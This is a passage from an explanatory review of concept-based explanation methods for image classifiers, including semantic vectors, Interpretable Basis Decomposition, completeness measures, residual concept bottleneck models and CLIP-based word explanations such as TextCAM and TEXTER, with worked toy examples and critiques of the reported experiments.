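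The similarity score also has no natural zero point. The network replaces negative results with zero, so neither its activations nor the entries of a semantic vector can be negative. Every similarity therefore lies between 0 and 1, and a plainly wrong word still gets a positive score if it shares a few active units with the picture. Some units may be active for almost any photograph, which would raise the scores of all the words. TCAV and Visual-TCAV reduce this problem by contrasting the concept's pictures with random ones, but a semantic vector uses only pictures of the concept.

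This may even favour vague words. If the example images for a word have little in common, their average will be close to the average of pictures in general, and so moderately close to everything. A picture that suits no word on the list would then tend to get a vague one. That could be why the streetcar was called "porous", but this is a guess, because Gu and Tresp don't report the similarities.

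The obvious remedy is to set a minimum similarity and give "none of these" as the explanation when no word reaches it. Gu and Tresp already have most of what this requires, because they define a neighbourhood around each semantic vector containing all directions within a chosen distance. A picture could lie outside every neighbourhood. But they also describe assigning each point in the space to its nearest vector, which gives every picture a word.

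With a well-chosen minimum, the explanation for the dalmatian would be "freckled, material: none of these" and the one for the streetcar would be "metal, texture: none of these". These are better than the originals because they show the reader when no word on the list fits. Network Dissection already applies a cut-off like this to units.

Each word probably needs its own minimum score, because a single value for all 57 would be too strict for the varied words and too lenient for the uniform ones. And if "plastic" for the dalmatian scored higher than "metal" for the streetcar, no common minimum could remove the first and keep the second. Setting each minimum requires pictures that people have marked as showing the property or not. These should be ordinary photographs of objects, because DTD's frame-filling textures will score higher than a fence in a garden.

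Requiring a minimum closeness would not make the explanations faithful either, because a bath towel may be very close to "knitted" even in a network that recognises bath towels by the rail they hang on.

### What the retrieved pictures show

The evidence that the texture and material vectors match their labels is visual. Gu and Tresp searched the ImageNet validation images, which they had not used to build any vector, for those closest to each texture and material. They show the top results and report that these contain the named property. The results are evidence that VGG16's activations encode textures and materials, even though it was never trained on classes such as "striped" or "wood".

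The search is weaker evidence for the explanations. It finds the best of 50,000 pictures for a given word, while an explanation has to find the best of 47 or ten words for a given picture. Good search results don't guarantee good explanations. The pictures closest to "plastic" may all show plastic objects, and "plastic" can still be the closest material to a dalmatian. Gu and Tresp also don't count how many of the retrieved pictures are correct, or report how far down the ranking the pictures still show the property.

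The colour vectors failed even this test, since the pictures closest to a colour's vector did not show that colour. Gu and Tresp conclude that colour isn't essential in the network's late layers. As further evidence, they converted the validation pictures to grey, copied the grey values into all three colour channels, and ran them through VGG16 and AlexNet. They report that accuracy did not fall significantly, but give no figures. The loss disappeared completely after retraining.

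The retraining result shows that a network can learn to classify images without colour, but not that the original network ignored it. The small loss before retraining is more relevant, but it is an average over 1,000 classes, so a few classes could still depend heavily on colour.

One of the two papers that Gu and Tresp cite for using ones and zeros also provides direct evidence for the other side. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, and gave all three versions to AlexNet. They conclude that colour can be very important for classification, at least in some cases. They could also recover the precise colours of a picture from the network's last layer. They tested AlexNet rather than VGG16, and one apple is a small sample, but their results make it hard to argue that late layers in such networks don't use colour.

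More likely, averaging failed to isolate the colour. Pictures labelled "red" may show cars, dresses and flowers, and in a layer that mainly separates kinds of object, their average will reflect the objects as much as the colour. If so, the failure is due more to the method than to VGG16. It also means that the explanation for the strawberry can't include "red", which many people would mention first.

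### What the change in probability shows

In one experiment, Gu and Tresp changed the activations and measured the effect on the prediction. For each of the 50,000 validation pictures, they kept the activations of units whose entries in the correct class's semantic vector exceeded 0.5 and set the rest to zero. They describe this as moving the picture closer to the class's vector.

| Change to the activations | Average change in the probability of the correct class |
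|---|---|
| Keep only the units marked for the class | +0.1929 |
| Keep the same number of units, chosen by shuffling the marks | +0.00000425 |
| Greatly raise the unit most associated with the class | +0.00000105 |
| Greatly raise a random unit | −0.00000067 |

In the last two rows, "greatly" means to 1.5 times the highest activation in the layer. Gu and Tresp infer that a class corresponds to a direction in the layer rather than to any single unit. They also use the shuffled version to argue that the size of the change is not the cause of the increase.

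The description of this experiment has a gap. A semantic vector has length 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1, and at most three entries can exceed 0.5. Keeping only three of the 4,096 units would presumably destroy the prediction. Gu and Tresp probably applied the 0.5 cut-off to the share of example images in which a unit is active, where it makes sense.

The result for the shuffled marks is also puzzling. Shuffling switches off a random selection of units, including many that the class needs, so the probability of the correct class should fall. It changed by only about four millionths on average, so either gains and losses cancelled almost perfectly or switching off the units barely affected the network. This comparison is therefore a less convincing control than it looks, although the large increase in the first row still needs explaining.

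Even if the numbers are exactly right, they concern only the 1,000 class vectors. The experiment shows that units usually active for stone walls help VGG16 recognise stone walls, at least once units that may favour other classes are removed. It uses no texture or material vectors, so it can't show that "cracked" contributed anything.

Gu and Tresp also use semantic vectors to improve heatmaps. When tracing a class score back to the pixels, they block the units of an earlier layer that have low entries in the class's vector. On both AlexNet and VGG16, the highlighted area then fell inside the box around the correct object more often than with the two original heatmap methods. This method is useful for a photograph with both a car and a bicycle, but it too relies on class vectors alone.

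### "Because" without a cause

The method doesn't support the causal "because" in the stone wall explanation, or Gu and Tresp's further claim that such explanations can ensure that a model's predictions rest on the correct low-level concepts.

VGG16 computes its class scores two layers after the first fully connected layer. If the method compares a picture's activations with the texture and material vectors, it uses neither those two layers nor the predicted class. If scrambling the weights of both layers made the network classify the stone wall as a streetcar, the explanation would still be "cracked, stone". The words describe the picture as the first fully connected layer encodes it. The method also wouldn't detect when a direction is close to the picture's activations but has no effect on the score, as with "cracked" in the first toy layer.

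There is reason to doubt that a network which encodes cracks and recognises stone walls uses the cracks to recognise the walls, though that would be a reasonable guess about a person. Gu (2023), in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, argues that standard convolutional networks rely on different visual cues from people, which makes their classifications hard to interpret. If this is right, the words that seem most natural for a picture are not a reliable guide to what the network used.

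One could test the claim by adapting Gu and Tresp's experiment. For a picture of a stone wall, one would keep only the units that are usually active for "cracked" and measure the probability of "stone wall", then repeat this for "knitted" and the other 45 textures. If "cracked" gave no higher a probability than the rest, that would count against the explanation. A higher probability would be harder to interpret, since many pictures of cracked surfaces are pictures of stone, and the units marked for "cracked" might be responding to the stone.

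## Reporting how much of a prediction the words leave out

Requiring a minimum similarity could keep words like "plastic" out of the explanation for a dalmatian, but readers would still have to guess how much of the prediction the remaining words account for. Some researchers therefore want every explanation to include that amount as a number.

Their argument holds for good lists as well as poor ones. Any list is finite, and training a network only for accuracy does not make it rely on the listed properties. A longer list may leave less out, but we have to measure how much less. Reporting "plastic 4%, unexplained 90%" (invented figures) for the dalmatian would explain little, but readers would at least know not to accept "plastic" as the explanation.

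### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) splits a class score into one part for each word and a remainder, called the residual. Its 660 words, taken from Network Dissection's Broden collection, name only objects and parts of objects, not textures, materials or colours.

The method has three steps:

1. For each concept, train a linear classifier to tell from the activations at one position whether the concept is there. Subtract the average of all the classifiers' weights and scale the result to length 1. This gives the concept vector q.
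2. Write the last layer's weights for the class, w, as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual vector r: w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r.
3. Multiply both sides by the picture's feature vector φ(x). Apart from a constant, this gives score(x) = s₁(q₁ · φ(x)) + … + sₙ(qₙ · φ(x)) + r · φ(x).

Dividing each concept's term in the last line by the score gives that concept's share of the prediction, and dividing r · φ(x) the same way gives the residual's share. Repeating the multiplication at each position gives a heatmap for each concept.

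The second step is a least-squares fit, which chooses the numbers s that make r as short as possible. The method adds one concept at a time, always the one that shortens r most. It allows only positive numbers because Zhou and colleagues consider "contains a hedge" easier to understand as a reason than "contains no sofa". If a network has several layers after the chosen one, the method replaces w with the gradient of the class score, so each picture gets its own fit.

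The toy layer from the start shows what this adds to a similarity score. The weights w for "stone wall" were (−3, 4, 0) and the picture was (3, 4, 0), which gave a score of 7. Scaled to length 1, "cracked" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "knitted" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The toy example skips the subtraction of the average. The best coefficient for a single concept is its dot product with w, which is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0 for "cracked" and 2.4 for "knitted". The method therefore drops "cracked", even though it was the concept closest to the picture.

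The method keeps "knitted", and the residual vector is (−3, 2.56, −1.92). For this picture, "knitted" contributes 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76 and the residual contributes −9 + 10.24 = 1.24, which add up to 7. The explanation is therefore "knitted 82%, residual 18%". The arithmetic is correct, but "knitted" is a strange reason to call something a stone wall. It gets the credit because its vector includes the second unit, which raised the score, and the only other word on the list doesn't fit that unit better.

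The small residual is also misleading because it is the sum of two large unnamed effects, −9 and 10.24, that nearly cancel. The residual makes up only 18% of this one score, but the residual vector is 88% as long as w, so most of what the class responds to has no name.

The shares can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. The picture (3, 4, 4) scores 7 too, but "knitted" contributes 13.44 and the residual contributes −6.44, which are 192% and −92% of the score. The percentages are easy to read only when every term is positive.

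### Hedges, sheep and tails

The main example in Zhou and colleagues is a photograph that a network labels "topiary garden". Seven words account for about 54% of the score: hedge (20.99%), palm (7.57%), tail (6.60%), brush (5.72%), sculpture (5.17%), sheep (4.53%) and flower (3.44%). The remaining 45.97% is the residual.

"Hedge" and "sculpture" are expected, but "sheep" and "tail" are more surprising. The share of 4.53% would be the same under any of three explanations. The network may respond to animal shapes, since gardeners often clip topiary into animals. It may instead respond to a dense, curly surface that clipped leaves share with fleece, which would call for a texture word, but the list had none. Or the fit may have credited "sheep" for the same reason that the toy example credited "knitted".

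Similarly, in VGG16, "airplane" contributes to a correct prediction of "crosswalk", and "sofa" to a correct prediction of "market". Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. That is possible, but a prediction that fits the list of words poorly would produce the same explanation. Telling the two apart would require adding sofas to the images, or removing them, and checking whether the prediction changes.

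The method is more convincing on a photograph of a recreation room that two networks misclassify. ResNet18 classifies it as an art school, with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 classifies it as a cafeteria, with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". The table in the picture is covered with playing cards, which could pass for drawings or maps, so both mistakes make sense.

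Zhou and colleagues also showed paid online workers two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and asked them to rate on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had at most four heatmaps. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers gave 200 ratings in total. On every network tested, workers on average preferred Interpretable Basis Decomposition to explanations built from Network Dissection's unit labels and to single heatmaps from CAM and Grad-CAM.

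In another test, the workers compared two networks that had made the same prediction, both explained by the same method. With the new method, they rated ResNet50 as more reasonable than the weaker networks AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. Grad-CAM did about as well or slightly worse, and CAM did worse.

These ratings show that people find the named parts plausible and can learn something from them about a network's quality, but they are not evidence that the shares are right. A worker who sees "sheep" in an explanation of a garden will probably rate the explanation lower, even if the network does respond to something sheep-like.

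For ResNet50 trained on scenes, the mean residual was 65.9%, so 660 words left about two thirds unexplained. Both of the method's introductory illustrations do better than that: the topiary garden, and a living room with a residual of 40.2%. Zhou and colleagues give the mean as the "magnitude of the residual", without specifying whether it refers to scores or to the length of r, and the toy example shows that the two can differ greatly. (A later paper quotes 65.9% as the share that the method *does* explain, which turns the result upside down.)

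### Completeness

A residual measured on scores depends on the picture. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure instead how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover over many pictures:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

To measure the accuracy from concepts alone, they compute how close each part of a picture is to each concept vector and set low values to zero. They then train a small network to turn these scores back into activations, which they pass through the unchanged later layers of the original network. If the concepts contain everything those layers need, the accuracy should barely drop.

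Suppose a network has 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, where guessing gives 10% and the concepts alone give 58%. The completeness is (58 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.6. With two equally common classes, guessing would give 50%, and the same 58% would mean a completeness of only 8/40, or 0.2.

Low completeness doesn't mean that many words are missing. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each of ten properties is present in half of all pictures, independently of the others, and a network answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows whether nine of the properties are present can do no better than guess the answer, so the completeness of those nine is 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1.

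Crediting the tenth concept with the whole gain would also be wrong. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness among the concepts using Shapley values from game theory, which average the gain from adding each concept over all possible orders of adding them. In this example, each concept gets 0.1.

A weakness of the definition is that it compares accuracies and doesn't check whether the concepts reproduce the network's own answers. If the network and the predictions made from the concepts are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different pictures, the completeness is 1 even though they disagree on a fifth of the pictures.

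*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing outputs directly. It proves two limits for methods that can rebuild a layer's activations from concepts. The smallest possible error in recovering the network's output from the concepts is no greater than the error from running the original later layers on the rebuilt activations. That error is no greater than L times the error in the rebuilt activations, where L is the most by which the later layers can magnify a change. If the rebuilt activations are off by 0.1 (as a root mean square) and L is 5, the outputs are off by at most 0.5.

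The guarantee works in only one direction, so a large rebuilding error may still be harmless if the later layers don't use what the concepts leave out. Kůr and colleagues also distinguish recovering the output from having contributions that add up. When everything from the concepts to the score is linear, the contributions add up exactly to the score of the *rebuilt* picture, which may differ from the original score. Interpretable Basis Decomposition avoids this mismatch by keeping r in the sum.

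A set of concepts can be complete without meaning anything to people. Yeh and colleagues point out that, in that case, the network may be relying on things that are hard to explain.

### ELUDE

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear model to predict the network's answer using only words that people have already attached to the pictures, with a penalty that keeps the number of words small. It then freezes this model and adds a few unnamed features from the network's last layer to cover what the words missed. It adds the features second because a model that could use them from the start could predict the answer without the words.

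They applied this to a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using 112 labelled objects and parts, and to two classifiers of 200 bird species, using 112 labelled attributes such as bill colour. To get an upper limit for the scenes, they fitted a linear model to all the last layer's features on the same pictures.

| Network explained | Words alone | Words and unnamed features | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
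| Scenes, indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | not needed | 97.7% |
| Scenes, 16 categories | 46.2% | over 75%, with 8 features | 78.0% |
| Birds, trained on the same attributes | 29.4% | over 80%, with 8 features | not given |
| Birds, ordinary ResNet18 | 26.6% | over 80%, with 32 features | not given |

Each figure is the share of pictures for which the explanation gives the same answer as the network. Six words (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) are enough for the indoor and outdoor scenes. For 16 categories, the method uses 29 words and explains less than half of the network's answers.

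Even 46.2% may overstate how well the words explain the network's answers. The words recover 99.0% of its "home/hotel" answers, but only 14.2% of its "workplace" answers and none of its answers for seven of the 16 categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest this is partly because the pictures contain more homes and hotels than other scenes. An explanation that always answered "home/hotel" would then match the network fairly often, and ELUDE doesn't subtract chance performance, whereas Yeh and colleagues do.

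ELUDE also lets a word lower a class's score. For example, "sky" lowers the score for "shopping and dining". Interpretable Basis Decomposition would have to leave this useful evidence in the residual.

The linear model is fitted without using anything inside the network, and like TCAV it can fail to separate properties that usually occur together. A high explained share therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. A low share is more informative, because it means these words, at least when added up, can't account for what the network does.

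### Classifiers with a residual path

The true attributes explain less of the third network's output in the table than one would expect. That network is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the attributes first and then works out the species from those predictions alone, so the true attributes should explain nearly all of its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues say they don't because the model represents each attribute as a continuous value rather than a yes or no, and needs the exact values to be accurate.

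In effect, such a model has a residual hidden in its words. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows how large it can be. The paper uses small pictures of clothing in ten classes and only eight concepts, such as "tops", which can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt. Even with every concept correct, a linear classifier reaches only 60% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, so its "concepts" must have carried a great deal of other information. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones cut its accuracy to about 60%.

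This is a good argument for giving the missing evidence its own path, where it can be measured. The simplest design adds two numbers, a score worked out from the concepts and a score from the residual path. Recent results show how much such a path may carry when the list is short. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed most of the concepts from two standard collections:

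| Collection | Concepts kept | Best model limited to concepts | With a residual path | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 50 classes | 9 of 85 | 68.4% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Birds, 200 classes | 22 of 112 | 49.0% | 68.2% | 64.8% |

With the full lists, the residual path improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point. For the nine animal concepts, Yeh and colleagues' formula gives (68.4 − 2)/(92.5 − 2), or about 0.73. This comparison is rough because the 68.4 and 92.5 figures come from separately trained models.

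The main objection to a residual path is that the network may rely on it instead of the concepts. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a network to use the concepts if the residual path can supply the answer by itself. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) tests for this by replacing the path's output with something that doesn't depend on the picture. The score is the share of predictions that stay the same, so a score of 0.6 means the prediction changes for 40% of the pictures.

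Models trained only for accuracy got low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for relying on the residual path, the scores rose, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy. In judging whether a face is young, one model's accuracy went from 84.94% to 84.75%, while its largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". The large residual in the first version was therefore mostly unnecessary.

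Marcou and colleagues found the same danger by correcting concepts by hand. If a model relies on its concepts, correcting them should make it more accurate. With 500 residual units and no safeguard, corrections barely changed the accuracy on the reduced bird collection. They then trained the model to give the right answer after a correction, and its accuracy rose above 90% when they corrected all 22 concepts. Their model also learns which residual values tend to go with which concepts, so correcting a concept also adjusts the residual.

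Kalampalikis and colleagues use a cruder safeguard, switching off the whole residual path at random during training. When they almost never switched it off, the models relied more on the residual path than on the concepts. With the safeguard, their clothing model still reached 92.4% accuracy, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network.

Removing the residual isn't a good answer either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports trying this on a text model whose internal state is a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The measured contribution of concepts rose to 100%, but only because no other component was left to carry information. The model became clearly worse, and the developers kept the residual.

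### What a residual may contain

A residual is whatever remains after subtraction, so a missing word is only one possible reason for a large one. A word may also be on the list but have a poor concept vector, and whatever that vector fails to capture ends up in the residual. Zhou and colleagues' concept classifiers, for example, had a mean average precision (a measure of detection quality, at most 1) of 0.80 on ResNet50 but only 0.63 on AlexNet.

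The residual can also be large when the words are sufficient but the model combines them too simply. Debot and Marra describe a task in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express this rule, so a linear model has to use its residual path for the combinations.

Looking at pictures can give some idea of what the words leave out. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that their residual path varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the eight concepts can't identify, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the pictures that most strongly activated ELUDE's unnamed features and saw castle-like buildings, bowling alleys and people eating, which would be easy to name and add to the list. They warn, though, that having only a few unnamed features doesn't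 make a model sufficiently interpretable.

Zhou and colleagues say the residual need not approach zero even with a very long list of words, because a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept.

Their 65.9% doesn't show how much of this is texture and material, because they left those words out. One could add "cracked", "stone" and the other texture and material words and fit the class weights again. The residual vector would almost certainly get shorter, but adding random vectors would have the same effect, because an extra direction never makes a least-squares fit worse. The words would explain something only if they shortened the residual more than the same number of random directions.

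## Enlarging the vocabulary with language models

Some of the evidence in a residual would be easy to name if the list had the right words. A language model can supply thousands of phrases in seconds, such as "short fur" for a dalmatian or "corrugated metal" for a roof. Every new word used to need its own example images, but a vision-language model removes this requirement by comparing a picture directly with any phrase.

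Someone who has to collect pictures for each word will mostly test the words they already suspect. A list of thousands of words that takes no extra work to test may also lead to an explanation containing a word that nobody would have thought to try.

### How a vision-language model learns

Most of these methods use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, and the other, the text encoder, turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them.

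Each training step takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and computes the cosine similarity s_ij between every picture i and every caption j. The loss for picture i is

loss_i = −log( exp(s_ii / t) / (exp(s_i1 / t) + … + exp(s_iN / t)) ),

where t is a small number that controls how much differences in similarity count. The fraction is large when the picture is much closer to its own caption than to the others. Training also computes the same loss for each caption against all the pictures, then adjusts both networks to reduce the average.

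Suppose a batch has three pairs, t is 0.1, and the first picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption, and of 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. The fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the picture's similarity to its own caption to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

After training, CLIP can classify a picture without labelled examples. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dalmatian", and chooses the class whose phrase is closest to the picture. The choice of phrase greatly affects accuracy, according to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025).

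This training rewards only what helps to tell one caption from another. People who write captions usually name the things in a picture and seldom mention that a wall is cracked, so CLIP probably learns less about surfaces than about objects. Its results on DTD are consistent with this. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, report that a small version of CLIP picks the right one of DTD's 47 adjectives for 43.2% of the pictures. The same model is right for 62.0% of ImageNet pictures, where it has 1,000 classes to choose from. (Some of the errors on DTD may be reasonable answers, since several adjectives can suit one picture.)

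Newer models are better, at least with objects. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, a larger version of CLIP reaches 77.0% on ImageNet, while all the newer models reach 83–85%. They would presumably do better on DTD too, but surfaces seem to remain a weak point. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested leading models on matching shapes, textures and materials, and found a major gap in the abilities of all of them. In *An analysis of vision-language models for fabric retrieval*, Giuliari, Pattan and colleagues (2025) searched for fabric samples by description. Listing a fabric's attributes helped, especially for visually complex fabrics, but the task was still hard for models without special training. Adding texture words is of limited use if the model can't distinguish the textures they describe.

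### Translating a classifier's activations

CLIP's text vectors can't be compared directly with the activations of another network, such as an ImageNet classifier. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, solve this with a single linear layer. They run ImageNet's training pictures through both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder, then choose a matrix W and a vector b that minimise the average of

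|W f(x) + b − e(x)|²,

where f(x) is the classifier's feature vector for picture x and e(x) is CLIP's. The translated vector W f(x) + b can then be compared with any phrase. Once the layer is trained, new words need no further training and no example images.

The translation works surprisingly well. For "red food", the closest ImageNet classes included American lobster, and the lobster pictures furthest from the phrase showed uncooked lobsters. ImageNet networks could classify pictures using phrases alone, and in a few cases they did better than CLIP, particularly at recognising colours. This makes it more likely that averaging caused Gu and Tresp's colour vectors to fail, since a linear layer can recover colour from the late features of similar networks.

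However, the linear layer learns to predict what CLIP computes for a picture, so it can add associations that the classifier doesn't have. For example, a classifier might have a single unit that is active for dalmatians. Nearly all the dalmatians in the training pictures have spots, so the layer learns to translate that unit into something close to "spotted". If the classifier mistakes a plain white dog for a dalmatian, the explanation will still include "spotted", although neither the picture nor the unit contains any information about spots.

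Like Gu and Tresp's method, Text-to-Concept ignores the class score. In an example from a later paper, it explains the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions", because the cat is lying among them. TextCAM and TEXTER try in different ways to restrict the words to the evidence for the predicted class.

### TextCAM

Many heatmap methods multiply each activation map in a late layer by a weight for the predicted class and add up the results. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same weights to vectors in CLIP's space and adds those up instead.

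Their original word list contains adjectives and nouns for colours, materials, textures, shapes, objects and parts. For ImageNet, they extended it by asking ChatGPT for as many single words and short set phrases as possible. They requested words for colours, textures, shapes, abstract concepts and things, including animals, plants, landforms and manufactured objects with their parts. Materials weren't part of the request, so the words for them may come mostly from the original list.

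The method attaches words to activation maps as follows:

1. Run a set of reference pictures through the classifier and record the average activation of each map for each picture.
2. For each map j, take the 100 pictures with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. Find the direction p_j in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups, which means that the groups lie far apart along it compared with the spread within each group.
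3. For the picture to explain, compute T = w₁a₁p₁ + w₂a₂p₂ + … over all the maps, where a_j is the average activation of map j and w_j is its weight for the class.
4. Find a few phrases whose CLIP vectors, multiplied by positive numbers, add up to something close to T. The fit has a penalty for using many phrases and another for using near-synonyms. The explanation is usually the top five.

None of these steps needs labelled pictures. A further step sorts the activation maps into one group per phrase and draws a heatmap for each group. For an American egret, the heatmaps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlight different regions.

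Step 3 gives TextCAM an important advantage over Text-to-Concept. When a network's last layer is linear, w_j × a_j can be the exact contribution of map j to the class score. In the earlier toy layer, the contributions to "stone wall" were −9, 16 and 0, so T would be −9p₁ + 16p₂. If the first map responded to cracks, T would correctly point away from "cracked", because that map lowers the "stone wall" score.

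Step 4 resembles Interpretable Basis Decomposition and also leaves a residual. But Zhao and colleagues use the fit only to select phrases and don't report the residual's size, so readers see five words without knowing whether they account for most of T or very little of it.

Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on computer-generated scenes with red and blue cubes and balls. They trained two classifiers on the same frozen network, one for shape and one for colour. The two heatmaps were nearly identical because both covered the object. Choosing from six words, TextCAM gave the right shape for the shape classifier and the right colour for the colour classifier in all 100 of each classifier's test pictures.

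This shows that words can distinguish two classifiers that look at the same place. But in this test the right word was always the name of the class, so a program that repeated the classifier's answer would also have scored 100% if the classifiers made no mistakes. A harder test would use a classifier whose evidence differs from its label, such as one that recognises cubes by their colour.

They did build something close to this. In the training pictures for a three-way shape classifier, 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. They then found the 175 of 2,048 features most useful for recognising colour and set them to zero. On test pictures with balanced colours, shape accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, and TextCAM's words shifted from colours towards shapes. The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence about TextCAM, because a separate linear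 classifier for colour selected the features. The shift in the words is better evidence, because it shows that TextCAM's words for these features agree with what the separate classifier found.

In a third test, they trained four networks, one each on photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings, and used 590 words for colour, shape and texture. For the sketches and drawings, the top word usually described a shape. For clip art, colour words were relatively more common. These results make sense, but a person who knew nothing about the networks would probably show the same pattern when describing the pictures, since sketches have little colour. Giving the same pictures to all four networks would have been more informative.

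### TEXTER

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, take the cushions as their starting point. Their method, TEXTER, doesn't translate the photograph's features into words. It first creates a new image that shows only the features that mattered to the decision:

1. Rewrite the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses them as a few active features.
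2. Use integrated gradients, as Visual-TCAV does, to measure how much each feature contributed to the class score, and keep the top six.
3. Generate an image that activates those six features as strongly as possible, adjusting it over 512 steps under a constraint that keeps it similar to natural images.
4. Cut six patches from this image, run them through the classifier and translate the results into CLIP's space with the linear layer from Text-to-Concept.
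5. Compare the translated vectors with a bank of phrases and report the closest three.

The bank has 130 phrases for each class. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the class name alone. Its prompt specifies phrases of one to three words that describe the object or its surroundings without naming the object, and gives examples for a lemur: long tail, large eyes, gray fur, trees, branches, forest. A vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph.

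For the cat, TEXTER replaces "cushions" with "whisker spots". For a picture that a network labels "person", Text-to-Concept gives "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER gives "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

The generated images contain evidence for the class. ResNet-50 gave them the same label as the original photograph 83% of the time, and a vision transformer did so 99% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained without labels did so only 48% of the time. Without the sparse autoencoder, the transformer's rate fell to 11%.

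An image that activates a feature very strongly may look different from whatever activated it in the photograph. When a network labels a water snake "stick insect", TEXTER's explanation includes "slender antennae", which the snake doesn't have. Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the network mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. That is plausible, but the phrase describes what the features normally respond to, and someone still has to work out what activated them in this photograph.

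The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The first two columns show CLIP's ratings of the similarity between the phrases and ImageNet pictures. The last two use photographs that may contain several objects. Another model marks the region each phrase refers to, and the test measures the class score while gradually adding those regions to a blank image or removing them from the original.

| Method | Match to TEXTER's images | Match to the photographs | Score when adding regions (higher is better) | Score when removing regions (lower is better) |
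|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases from the bank | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.231 | 0.317 | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.238 | 0.311 | 0.490 | 0.280 |

The first column favours TEXTER, which chose its phrases by comparing them with the same images. Text-to-Concept wins in the second column for the corresponding reason. Yamauchi and colleagues rightly argue that a match to the photograph measures description rather than explanation, but that doesn't make the first column a fair comparison.

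The last two columns are better evidence. TEXTER did best on both measures for all five networks tested, although often by small margins. But in photographs with several objects, a method can do well by choosing phrases about the right object, even if they name the wrong property. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that the test may fail to separate "cat body" from "striped pattern", because the two cover much the same pixels. Most texture and material words have this problem.

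The random phrases do almost as well as the others throughout the table. One reason is that the comparison with CLIP puts the class name in front of the phrases ("a photo of a cat showing…"), so the name raises every method's score. Another is that the bank is written for the predicted class. If all 130 phrases are about cats, any three will sound like a sensible explanation of "cat". This makes it hard to discover that a network relies on something unexpected, and a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the method works. TextCAM's single list for all classes is better in this respect, because its explanations can include phrases that make no sense for the class.

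TEXTER also can't report a relevant phrase that is missing from its bank, as Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest treating uniformly low similarities or an unstable ranking as a warning that the bank is too small. This is sensible, but it again requires choosing a minimum similarity, a problem that a larger bank doesn't solve.

Some phrases in the bank describe things a photograph cannot show. For a bird called a bee-eater, TEXTER's explanations of two transformers include "pair bonding behavior" and "mating display". Yamauchi and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers use the relation between two birds. They may be right, but "two birds close together" would describe the same evidence without implying that the network has knowledge of bird behaviour.

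### CE-FAM

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) also translates activations into CLIP's space, but it uses a small network that takes input from several layers, since late layers may have lost low-level information. To measure how much a word matters, it finds the 20 channels most relevant to that word, masks them one at a time and records how far the class score falls. The result measures the effect of changing the network's activations, which neither TextCAM nor TEXTER measures for individual words.

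In one example, ResNet50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative effect on the score for "indigo bunting". When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow regions of the photograph, the network gave the right answer. An explanation that uses a word such as "yellow" needs this kind of evidence, although covering a region also hides its texture and shape.

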